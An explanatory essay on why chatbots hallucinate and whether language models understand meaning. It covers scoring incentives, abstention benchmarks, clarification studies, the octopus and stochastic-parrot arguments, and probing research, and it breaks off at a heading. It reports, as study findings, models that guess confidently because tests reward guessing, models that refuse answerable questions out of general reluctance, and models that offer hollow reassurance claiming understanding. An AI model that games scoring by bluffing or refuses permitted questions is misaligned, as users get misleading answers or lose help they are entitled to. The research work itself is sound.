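A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and the theorem accounts for this with δ. Suppose "I don't know" makes up 10% of the training text. The program gives it a probability of 100%, so δ is 90%, and the bound no longer requires any errors. But the program has not learned the distribution of the text, and its training loss is infinite.

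A program that recites documents from an error-free corpus also makes no errors, but it can't produce or predict a new sentence. A model that matched the training distribution perfectly would make no errors either, but learning to do so would take a prohibitive amount of text. The theorem therefore applies to models that learn from a limited sample, write new text and are roughly calibrated. Experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues showed that base models that answer directly fit this description fairly well.

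A calibrated model can state falsehoods confidently because its uncertainty is in the probabilities, which the user doesn't see. If the model gives each of 365 dates an equal chance, the software draws one and prints it in an ordinary sentence. The sentence looks the same as it would if the model had given that date a 99% chance.

Kalai and colleagues' proof about hallucination uses only the probabilities of whole strings, so it applies to any system fitted to the distribution of text, however the system produces its words. They therefore reject next-word prediction as the basic explanation. According to that common explanation, a sentence that begins "Adam Kalai was born on" commits the model to giving a date, whether or not it has learned one. Kalai and colleagues also point out that people speak one word at a time. Aboulalaâ likewise looks to the training criterion. He argues that the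 direction of the Kullback-Leibler divergence affects how the model treats unlikely text, and therefore its tendency to hallucinate. Writing one token at a time may still add errors of its own, and Kalai and colleagues' theorem does not exclude this.

The birthday theorem also assumes that each fact is random and independent of the others, but many real facts are partly predictable. A person's name, for example, is a clue to their nationality. A model can therefore guess such facts more accurately than it can guess birthdays.

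### Why the guessing survives post-training

None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know". Post-training could bring a chatbot closer to this by teaching it to decline when its answer is probably wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do so, because most tests of language models give zero for both a wrong answer and a blank.

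Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has a probability c of being right can expect

> c − (1 − c)·L

points from answering. If L is zero, this is never worse than saying "I don't know", even for a blind guess. With a penalty, answering pays only if c is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows the expected score for a random guess at a birthday and for two better-informed answers.

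| Penalty for a wrong answer | Random birthday | 60% sure | 95% sure | Answering pays if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.99 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.99 | −0.60 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 9 | −8.97 | −3.00 | 0.50 | 90% |

The ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, depends on whether the scoring penalizes errors. According to OpenAI, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two percentage points higher. Subtracting the error rate from accuracy gives −51 for o4-mini and −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

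Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, and nine of them gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, may still score that reply below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

This shows that the tests favor guessing, but not that they cause it. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers choose their data, training methods and final models partly by test scores. Reinforcement learning could create the same incentive more directly if the program that checks the answers gives zero for both wrong and blank answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning by Song and colleagues that this type of training can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions.

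### Abstention and its costs

An experiment in the *Nature* paper tested a simple way to make models abstain. Four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system replied "I don't know" if they did not. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

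One proposal, called an open rubric, is to state the scoring rule in the question. When the instructions said that only correct answers would earn credit, the models stopped abstaining, and the method chose the better of the two answers instead. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was then 73% with the method and 71% without it. The method also improved scores at every penalty tested. Without it, all four models answered too often even when told the penalty, and when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, their scores were negative and they would have done better by declining every question.

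The instructions strongly affected a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. It declined 63.2% of the ordinary SimpleQA questions and got 20.8% wrong. When told that only correct answers counted, it declined 1.5% and got 76.7% wrong. Its accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%, so most of the extra answers were wrong. But as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people who use chatbots rarely say how sure an answer should be, so a model has to judge this for itself.

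Two models with equal knowledge can hallucinate at very different rates. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models on descriptions of people, places and other entities. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave a matching description for 38.8% of them, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer more often. In the same test, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions, which made them much less useful.

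A model can also decline more often without being better at recognizing what it does not know. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six models on concepts that do not exist. The models wrongly accepted a concept 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and invented an explanation 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. A question about meaning assumes the concept exists, and the models often went along with that assumption even though they might have rejected the concept if asked directly. Models that declined more of the invented concepts also tended to decline more of the real ones, so part of their apparent reliability was a general reluctance to answer.

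The best models have improved a great deal in one year. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, introduced a set of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and even the best models scored just above zero. A separate figure, the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. According to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 48%.

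In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54. By then the company had removed the easiest questions, which lowered most models' net scores, so the gain is probably larger than it looks.

The most accurate model was Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. When it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two thirds of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which with its net score implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Fable is the better choice if there is no penalty for wrong answers, but if each one loses three points, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable about 2.

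### Search and its limits

Search can supply a fact missing from the training text, such as a birthday on a web page. It works best on short questions with a single answer. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, which is near the ceiling because an estimated 3% of the test's own answers are wrong.

They then built a harder test from 950 questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and computer code. Each conversation had two follow-up questions, and the models had to cite sources for their factual claims. An automated judge read the cited sources and counted a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support it. For code, it looked for invented packages and functions instead. Search lowered the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with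 reasoning, though it made Opus slightly worse at code. Newer models have since replaced both. The judge disagreed with human annotators on about 12% of its decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

Search helped the models find real sources more than it helped them report those sources correctly. On questions about research papers, it reduced GPT-5.2's rate of bad references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of the model's claims still contained something the source did not support. One reason was that the models could not open many papers in PDF format. A user who checks only that the reference exists would miss most of these errors.

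In the three subjects that required citations, the models also hallucinated more as conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later, which suggests that the models were continuing from their own mistakes. In the coding conversations, the hallucination rate fell with each turn, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

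Fan and colleagues also compared obscure real artworks and papers with invented ones. The models more often declined questions about the invented works and more often answered wrongly about the real ones. The researchers suggest that a real work, unlike an invented one, leaves some trace in the training text, which gives a guess a small chance of being right. This fits the theory's emphasis on rare facts, although *PhantomBench* shows that models do not reliably reject inventions.

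Models that write code sometimes tell the user to install a software package that does not exist, and this kind of hallucination has hardly declined. A model can easily learn the conventions for package names, but which of the possible names exist is largely arbitrary. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned. The best model in a 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%. The 2026 group included smaller, cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, so the strongest current systems may do better.

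Besides search, Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, review methods based on better prompts, explicit reasoning and changes to training. They conclude that no single method eliminates hallucination and that combinations are the most promising. Search does not help a model that miscounts letters. When a search finds no answer, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing.

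All these remedies depend on the question itself being enough to determine which answers are correct. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, but gets an answer about cellphones. Every sentence in the reply may be true, so it isn't an error under their theory. Detecting the mistake requires information about what the user meant, which neither a better corpus nor a web search can provide.

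## Three meanings of "ungrounded", and the argument from form to meaning

People who call a chatbot's reply "ungrounded" can mean that its words have no connection to the world, that no evidence supports it, or that the chatbot never established what the user meant. These faults have different remedies. Web search, for example, can supply evidence but can't reveal what the user meant.

### Symbols, facts and conversations

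Symbol grounding is the connection between words and the things in the world they stand for. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which is how a system's symbols could have a meaning of their own instead of one that is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). The problem resembles trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what the words stand for.

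Dictionaries work for people because people already know some of the words. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, suggests that this knowledge almost certainly depends on the ability to pick out, through the senses and action, the things the words name. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad proposed solving the problem for machines by combining a system of symbols with a neural network.

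A statement is factually grounded when a source or evidence supports it. Hallucinations lack this kind of grounding. Developers mean this kind when they say that search grounds a chatbot's answers in web pages. Fan and colleagues used an automated judge to test whether cited claims were grounded in this sense.

In conversational grounding, speakers check that they have understood each other. According to Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan (1991), they only need to understand each other well enough for their current purpose. A waiter may repeat an order once, while an air traffic controller listens to the pilot read back every instruction. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count clarification as part of grounding because a question, its answer and an acknowledgement give both speakers evidence that they understand each other.

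Suppose a user writes "I can't do this any more", and a chatbot replies "I understand, I'm here with you." The claim to understand has little factual grounding, because "this" could mean a job, a marriage or life itself. "I'm here with you" is true only if it means that the software will answer the next message, since nobody is present. The reply also lacks conversational grounding, because the chatbot claims an understanding that it and the user haven't worked to reach. Researchers disagree about whether the reply's words have symbol grounding.

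The table compares this reply with three others to the same message, all invented.

| Reply | Symbol grounding | Factual grounding | Conversational grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: "I understand, I'm here with you" | Disputed | Poor | None |
| The same words from a friend who wrongly assumes that the message is about work | Yes | Poor | None |
| Chatbot: a correct helpline number from a health service's website | Disputed | Good | None |
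| Chatbot: "What has been happening?" | Disputed | No claim to support | Begun |

The friend's words mean something, but the friend has misunderstood. The helpline number may be what the user needs, even though the chatbot asked no questions before giving it.

### How often chatbots check what a user meant

Conversational grounding is fairly easy to measure because its signs appear in a transcript. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted clarifying questions (which check the meaning of something already said), follow-up questions (which ask for more), and messages that only acknowledge (such as "I see"). They used 100 online conversations in which one person gave another emotional support. At each of the supporter's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write its own message.

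The human supporters asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of their messages, compared with 10.8% for GPT-3.5. People asked clarifying questions in about 3% of messages, and GPT-3.5 asked none. The study also covered English lessons and appeals for charity. On average, the model used the three techniques 77.5% less often than people did.

Shaikh and colleagues concluded that training on preferred and rejected replies reduces this behaviour, but their figures for emotional support are mixed. In an open model, this training lowered follow-up questions from 20% to 16% of messages but raised clarifying questions from 0.5% to 0.9% and acknowledgements from 12% to 19%. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. It raised GPT-3.5's follow-up questions to 42%, well above the human rate, so the model could ask them but rarely did by default.

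*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) used records of real conversations with chatbots. Users clarified something in 6% of their messages, and chatbots in 2% of theirs. From this, the paper states that models clarify three times less often than humans, but the comparison is between users and assistants. In a separate set of conversations, a person played the assistant and also clarified in only 2% of messages. The tasks differed, but the low rate may partly reflect the assistant's role.

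The assistants differed more strikingly in how much they wrote. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for people in the assistant's role. A chatbot often supplied several answers instead of asking which one the user wanted.

The chatbots also produced many acknowledgements such as "I understand", which Shaikh and colleagues say offer a false sense of understanding. The 2023 study had found too few acknowledgements, probably because it counted them only when they made up the whole message. Misunderstandings tended to continue. In one set of records, 12% of conversations began with the user correcting or restating something, and after such a message, there was a 30% chance that the next one would do the same.

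Newer models still seldom ask questions when a request is vague. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information from real requests to a commercial assistant. For example, a request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to 10.8% of the vaguest requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.6%. The study did not test how often people would ask, and newer models have since replaced all three.

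Telling a model to ask more questions is a crude remedy. With such an instruction, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions about 47% of the vaguest requests, up from 2%, but it also asked about 43% of the requests that were already complete. Further training worked much better, producing questions about 91% of the vaguest requests and 5% of the complete ones. Zhang and colleagues blame ordinary post-training, which rewards direct answers. Pretraining may also contribute, because people who write web pages can't wait for readers to answer questions, so much of the text a model learns from was written by people guessing what readers want.

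However, a chatbot's questions may also make people more likely to accept faulty answers. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use a chatbot for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. For half of them, the chatbot asked two questions before answering. Each person received three answers, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. The people who had been asked questions still felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that a question had covered. The chatbot's answers to them also followed the preferences they had given, so the questions alone may not explain the whole effect.

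People who read a supportive reply may not notice that a question is missing. In *HEART* (2026), human raters compared replies by people and by models in 300 emotional-support conversations. They preferred the model's reply 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and the rest were ties. Hippocratic AI, a company whose own model ranked second, took part in the study. Because the raters were not the people who had asked for support, they could judge whether a reply sounded understanding, but not whether it matched what the person had meant.

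The study also used models as judges. When the models disagreed with the human raters, they tended to prefer warm replies that were not specific to the conversation, such as "That sounds really tough." Since developers also use models to judge replies during post-training, this preference could pass into new chatbots.

### The argument from form to meaning

A chatbot's questions would be empty if its words meant nothing. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, no matter how much text it receives. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) Their argument has three premises:

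1. Meaning connects language to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only language.
3. A system cannot learn a connection from data that show only one side of it.

If all three are true, a language model cannot learn meaning from its training data.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to achieve by using the expression. To understand is to recover i from e. To do this, the listener has to combine the dictionary meaning with what they know about the speaker and the situation, because "I can't do this any more" has the same dictionary meaning whether it comes from a tired runner or a person in despair. The intent has to be about something outside language, which can be a physical object, a bank account or an imaginary world.

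They use "form" to mean whatever people can observe of language itself, such as ink on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They use "language model" only for systems trained purely to predict text. So the argument applies directly to base models, but it applies to a finished chatbot only if post-training adds nothing except more form.

Bender and Koller support the premise about one-sided data with two imaginary tests. In one, a model trains on all the correctly written Java programs on GitHub, with no record of what they do when they run, and then has to give the output of a program. In the other, it trains on English text and photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. Bender and Koller readily admit that the tests are unfair, since their point is that the training data lack exactly what the model would need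 to pass.

They also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Toddlers learned a new word from a person attending to the same object, but not from someone speaking from behind a screen. This is good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about machines, which are trained on far more words than any child hears.

Bender and Koller discuss a weakness in the Java example themselves. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what result a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. It is not clear why this would be necessary. A model that can work out what the code does can more easily predict the expected result in a unit test, so ordinary pretraining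 already rewards any progress towards working that out.

### The octopus

The best-known part of the paper is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time, it can predict how B will respond to almost anything A writes. It also notices that some words appear in similar contexts. But it has never seen the objects the words stand for, so it could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects.

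The lonely octopus cuts the cable and begins to answer A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what ropes or coconuts are, but B often praised A's ideas in messages with similar wording, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts the answer because A assumes the sender understood the instructions.

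Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus can't connect the words with bears or sticks, so it can't offer anything useful. A would discover the deception at this point, but the bear eats A before that can happen. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

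The story suggests that the octopus doesn't understand and that its replies will eventually reveal this. The prediction about replies has not held up well for language models. Millière and Buckner report that the models can now reliably pass short Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. A current chatbot could give A some sensible advice, because its training text contains a great deal about bears and improvised weapons, while the octopus had heard only two people's conversations.

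This does not prove that the chatbot understands the advice. A defender of the argument can reply that the understanding belonged to the people who wrote about bears. But the defender can then no longer use poor answers as the sign that understanding is missing.

The small talk is more relevant to a message of comfort. Bender and Koller allow that the octopus could manage small talk, because such messages are mainly social and only need to be coherent. "I'm here with you" is one of these messages and would fit almost any sad conversation. But the person who receives it may be in a situation more like A's with the bear, where help depends on the particular facts.

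### The stochastic parrot

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors gave the argument its most famous label when they called a language model a "stochastic parrot". They described such a model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", using probabilities of how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by chance, which fits the random draw of each token.

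"Haphazardly" describes Shannon's word-by-word method better than it describes a modern model, which can keep a verb in agreement with a subject many words away. According to the same passage, a model's text also isn't grounded in an intent to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The corpus does contain many conversations between people, but the model only reads them. During pretraining, nobody reacts to what the model writes, so it gets no evidence that a listener has misunderstood it.

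In May 2026 Bender clarified that the phrase is a description, not an empirical hypothesis. On that reading, no one can refute it with a high test score or use it to predict which questions a chatbot will get wrong. By contrast, researchers can test the claim that a language model contains no model of the world by examining the inside of the network.

### Meaning as a place among concepts

Researchers were divided over the argument. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

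Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the premise that meaning has to connect language with something outside it. The word "justice" is meaningful although it has no obvious referent (a thing that the word stands for), and so is "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine can exist. Even for an ordinary object such as a postage stamp, the referents do not determine the word's meaning. People could recognize a stamp made of clear glass or one that existed only online, because a stamp is defined by its relation to payment, letters and delivery. On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a word's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts, and reference is one optional part of it.

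These examples defeat the simpler theory that every word gets its meaning from an object, but they do less damage to Bender and Koller's account. Their definition of meaning requires a communicative intent, and they explicitly allow intents about abstract or imaginary things. A person can use "justice" to convey an intent without being able to point to an object it names.

Conceptual role theory also provides an answer to the premise about one-sided data. Piantadosi and Hill compare text with measurements of the moon's movement. Scientists could build a theory of gravity from such measurements because gravity caused the movement. Human concepts likewise shaped the text people wrote, so a system that learns to predict the text may recover some relations between those concepts. For instance, a model may learn that people pay for stamps and attach them to letters. Whether models recover such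 relations depends on their internal workings and can't be settled from the type of training data alone.

Millière and Buckner raise several difficulties for the theory. If every concept gets its meaning from its relations to the others, changing one could alter the meanings of all of them. Statistical links between words may only simulate the inferences the theory requires. The philosopher Ned Block's version also requires concepts to connect sensory input with behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. For example, it can learn that comfort goes with sitting beside someone and listening, but it has never done either.

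### Words that inherit their reference

Another objection accepts that a model receives only text, but denies that text is bare form. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

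Luke had read only one sentence about Peano, and it contained the same mistake, so his one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. Yet when Luke writes "Peano", the word still refers to Peano, because he learned it from a community whose use of the name goes back to that person. This view is called externalism because it says that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. It also explains how someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can use both words correctly, by relying on people who know the difference.

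If a model trains on the sentence Luke read and then writes "Peano", its word may inherit its reference in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community, and they do not claim to have settled whether it does. They also note that their question differs from Bender and Koller's. A model's words might refer to things even if the model never learned which things.

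The main reply is that a language model may have no intention to use a name as others do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, thought that people who borrow a name must have this intention. Millière and Buckner describe two answers. Koch argues that the model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build models to continue the patterns of past usage. Pepp argues that no intention is necessary, and that mechanical repetition can pass on a word's reference.

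Neither answer easily explains how a model could introduce a new name, such as one for part of a picture it has just made out of typed characters, because there is no earlier usage to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald respond that if beliefs and intentions best explain a model's behaviour, it is reasonable to say that the model has them.

Externalism makes symbol grounding easier to obtain but less impressive. Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke knows almost nothing about him and what Luke says is false. A chatbot could therefore have symbol grounding for a name without factual grounding for what it says. "I'm here with you" is a harder case than "Peano" because "I", "here" and "you" refer to different people and places from one use to the next, so their history alone can't determine what they refer to. In a chat, "you" is presumably the person typing, but it is much less clear what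 place "here" could be.

### Ratings, running code and pictures

The premise that training supplies only form is weakest for chatbots that have gone through post-training. Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that this stage can give a model's internal states a function directed at the world. Millière and Buckner explain the theory of representation behind this kind of argument. An internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. The state also needs a function, meaning something it is supposed to track, because otherwise it could never misrepresent anything. A history of selection can provide that function, as evolution did for animals and as training may do for a neural network.

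Pretraining selects internal states that help to predict text, so the function of those states may concern only text. Post-training favours states that track what is true if raters reward answers for being true. But raters can reward only what seems true or helpful to them. A rater who approves of "I understand, I'm here with you" usually cannot check it against a real user's situation, so the reward may favour replies that merely sound understanding.

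Training on code provides a stronger connection. The model in the Java example never learns what a program does when it runs, but in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a computer runs the model's code and the result changes the weights. That result is information about something other than text patterns, and Bender and Koller accept that such data could let a system learn some meaning. This kind of training doesn't extend to a message of comfort, which has no output for a program to check.

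Images also weaken the premise. Many current chatbots train on pictures together with text about them, which supplies the link missing from the imaginary test with the dogs. Bender and Koller wrote in 2020 that a system could conceivably learn meaning from such data to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. Bender has since conceded that models trained on images and text may meet the 2020 definition in an "extremely thin way". A model that has learned from photographs what a coconut looks like still can't learn from them what a particular user meant by "this".

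## Whether good prediction requires understanding

People often argue, without relying on a theory of meaning, that chatbots understand nothing. They reason that developers trained the model to predict text, so predicting text is all it does, and a system that only predicts text does not understand it. The argument sounds stronger than it is, probably because its first premise is true of every base model.

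Millière and Buckner call the second step the redescription fallacy. An objective scores a network while an algorithm adjusts its weights, and networks that calculate in quite different ways can get the same score. Natural selection also has a single score, roughly the number of surviving offspring, but it has produced organs with other functions, such as eyes for seeing.

Suppose a corpus contains many multiplications, such as "37 × 48 = 1776". There are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, far more than any corpus will include with their products. A model can predict these products reliably only if it has some procedure that works on pairs it has never seen. Such a model would still be predicting the next token, but it would be doing so by multiplying.

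But a model can also improve its predictions by learning shortcuts. A number ending in 7 times a number ending in 8 always ends in 6, and the length of a product follows roughly from the lengths of the two factors. Each of these shortcuts lowers the loss without requiring the model to multiply. Training on prediction rewards both shortcuts and complete procedures, so researchers have to study the trained model to find out which it has learned.

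### A machine that looks up its replies

Good answers don't prove that a system understands, either. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine, known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up the user's words in a giant database of all possible exchanges and printing the reply stored there. Block offered it as a counterexample to the Turing test, since it could pass just by searching a list. If its reply to "I can't do this any more" were wise and kind, the credit would belong to whoever wrote that reply.

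Blockhead separates what a system says from the process that produces it. A rough calculation shows that language models can't work in the same way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible messages of 20 tokens. If only one in a billion made sense, 10^85 would remain, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). But a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each fits on an ordinary hard drive. Models also write new text, and Millière and Buckner cite evidence that their capacity to memorise is limited.

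Showing that a chatbot is not a lookup table doesn't show that it understands. A pocket calculator is not a lookup table either, and few people would say that it understands arithmetic. But anyone who uses Blockhead to argue that chatbots don't understand has accepted that the internal process matters, so the training objective alone can't settle the question.

### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

A subtler sceptic accepts that models do more than recite, and thinks they interpolate, handling new cases by relying on similar ones in the training data. For example, a model might write a condolence for a dead iguana by drawing on thousands of condolences for dogs. The sceptic expects models to fail at extrapolation, which means handling cases with little or no support in the training data.

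The best evidence that good prediction doesn't require understanding is that small changes to a familiar problem can ruin a model's performance. Millière and Buckner mention variations on the trick question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. The usual answer is that they weigh the same, but this is wrong if the question is changed to two kilograms of feathers. Models that could solve advanced mathematics problems have failed at such variations, which suggests that they recognised the riddle instead of comparing the weights.

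People have a related weakness in that they are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. In 2024 Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models, which were also less confident on the problems that people take longer to solve. Such errors would show that models can't reason only if they showed the same about people. Some failures have little to do with the skill being tested, as when a model miscounts the letters in "DEEPSEEK" because it processes text as tokens rather than single letters.

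The sceptic's claim also depends on what "similar" means. If two problems are similar only when their wording nearly matches, models clearly go beyond interpolation, because those trained only on adjacent subjects and verbs still got the verb right when the two were far apart. If problems are similar whenever the same abstract method solves both, much of what a good student does is also interpolation, and calling it that no longer identifies a defect. The sceptic needs a measure of similarity fixed before the test, because otherwise any success can be called interpolation afterwards.

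### Testing for an internal representation

Looking inside the network avoids some of this. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions for representation. An internal state must carry information about something, and the system must use that information. Researchers can test each condition separately. A state that varies with the thing but plays no part in the output fails the second.

Their example is grammatical number. The hypothesis is that a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" because somewhere in its layers it represents the subject as plural.

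To test for information, researchers run the model on many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, and record the list of numbers that one layer produces for a token. They then train a probe, a very simple classifier, to tell the two groups apart. A typical probe multiplies each number h in the list by a weight w and adds up the products:

> score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

A positive score means plural and a negative score means singular. If the probe is accurate on sentences it was not trained on, the layer carries information about grammatical number.

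To test whether the network uses this information, researchers change the list and let the network continue. Suppose the list is just (3, 1) and the probe's weights are (0.8, 0.6). The score is 2.4 + 0.6 = 3, so the probe classifies the list as plural. Subtracting three times the weights gives (0.6, −0.8), which scores zero, so this probe can no longer detect grammatical number. Subtracting six times the weights gives (−1.8, −2.6), which scores −3, so the probe classifies the list as singular. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, so a change in this one direction leaves nearly everything else in place. If the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects after information about grammatical number is erased, the model was using that information. In 2022, Lasri and colleagues found that erasing it directly impaired agreement.

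Researchers can apply the same tools to mistakes. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe reads "plural" at that point, and shifting the list towards "singular" corrects the verb, the mistake probably came from an internal state that misrepresented the subject as plural. This description assumes that the state's function is to track whether the subject is singular or plural.

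Probes can be misleading, particularly when they target something as general as truth. In 2024 Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had trained to recognise when a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negated versions of the same statements. They may have been detecting a feature that went along with truth in the training examples, such as being a simple positive sentence of the sort found in Wikipedia. So there is good evidence that models represent grammatical number, but much weaker evidence that they contain a general marker for truth.

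### From a board game to ordinary text

Because grammar is part of language, a sceptic can accept all this and still deny that a text predictor represents anything outside language. The classic test used Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on transcripts of Othello moves. They gave it no picture of the board and no statement of the rules.

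Later work by Nanda and colleagues showed that simple probes could read the state of the board from the model's internal numbers. When researchers changed those numbers to "flip" a square, the model's next move changed to one that would be legal on the altered board. The model had been trained only to predict moves, yet it had built and used something like a map of the game. This is evidence against the claim that a predictor can only track which words follow which.

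According to further studies from 2024, Othello-GPT has no single consistent method for working out the state of the board. It combines many local rules, some of which conflict, and their combined result is usually right. There is also no evidence that it plays out possible games to choose a move. Good prediction required some representation of the board, but not the orderly understanding one would hope for in a teacher of the game.

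Othello is a closed world with fixed rules, and evidence from ordinary language models is more mixed. Some of it concerns how a model matches people with facts about them, such as which city each person is in when a text places Ana in Paris and Ben in Rome. Feng and Steinhardt found in 2023 that language models do this by adding a kind of tag to their internal numbers, with matching tags for each person and their city.

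The argument "All mammals live on land; whales are mammals; so whales live on land" is valid, because the conclusion follows from the premises, but the conclusion is false. A system that applies a logical rule should accept the argument as valid whatever it is about, while a system that relies on associations will tend to reject it, since text about whales is mostly about the sea. Millière and Buckner report that a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found signs that ordinary language models do both. The models can form a general circuit, a part of the network that handles such arguments regardless of their content, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the network can override it, especially when the logic and the facts conflict.

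If one network can both reason and match patterns on the same sentence, then asking whether a model reasons or merely matches patterns is a poor question. Researchers may find a sound mechanism inside a model, but that mechanism won't necessarily determine the model's answer.

### Proofs that nobody had written

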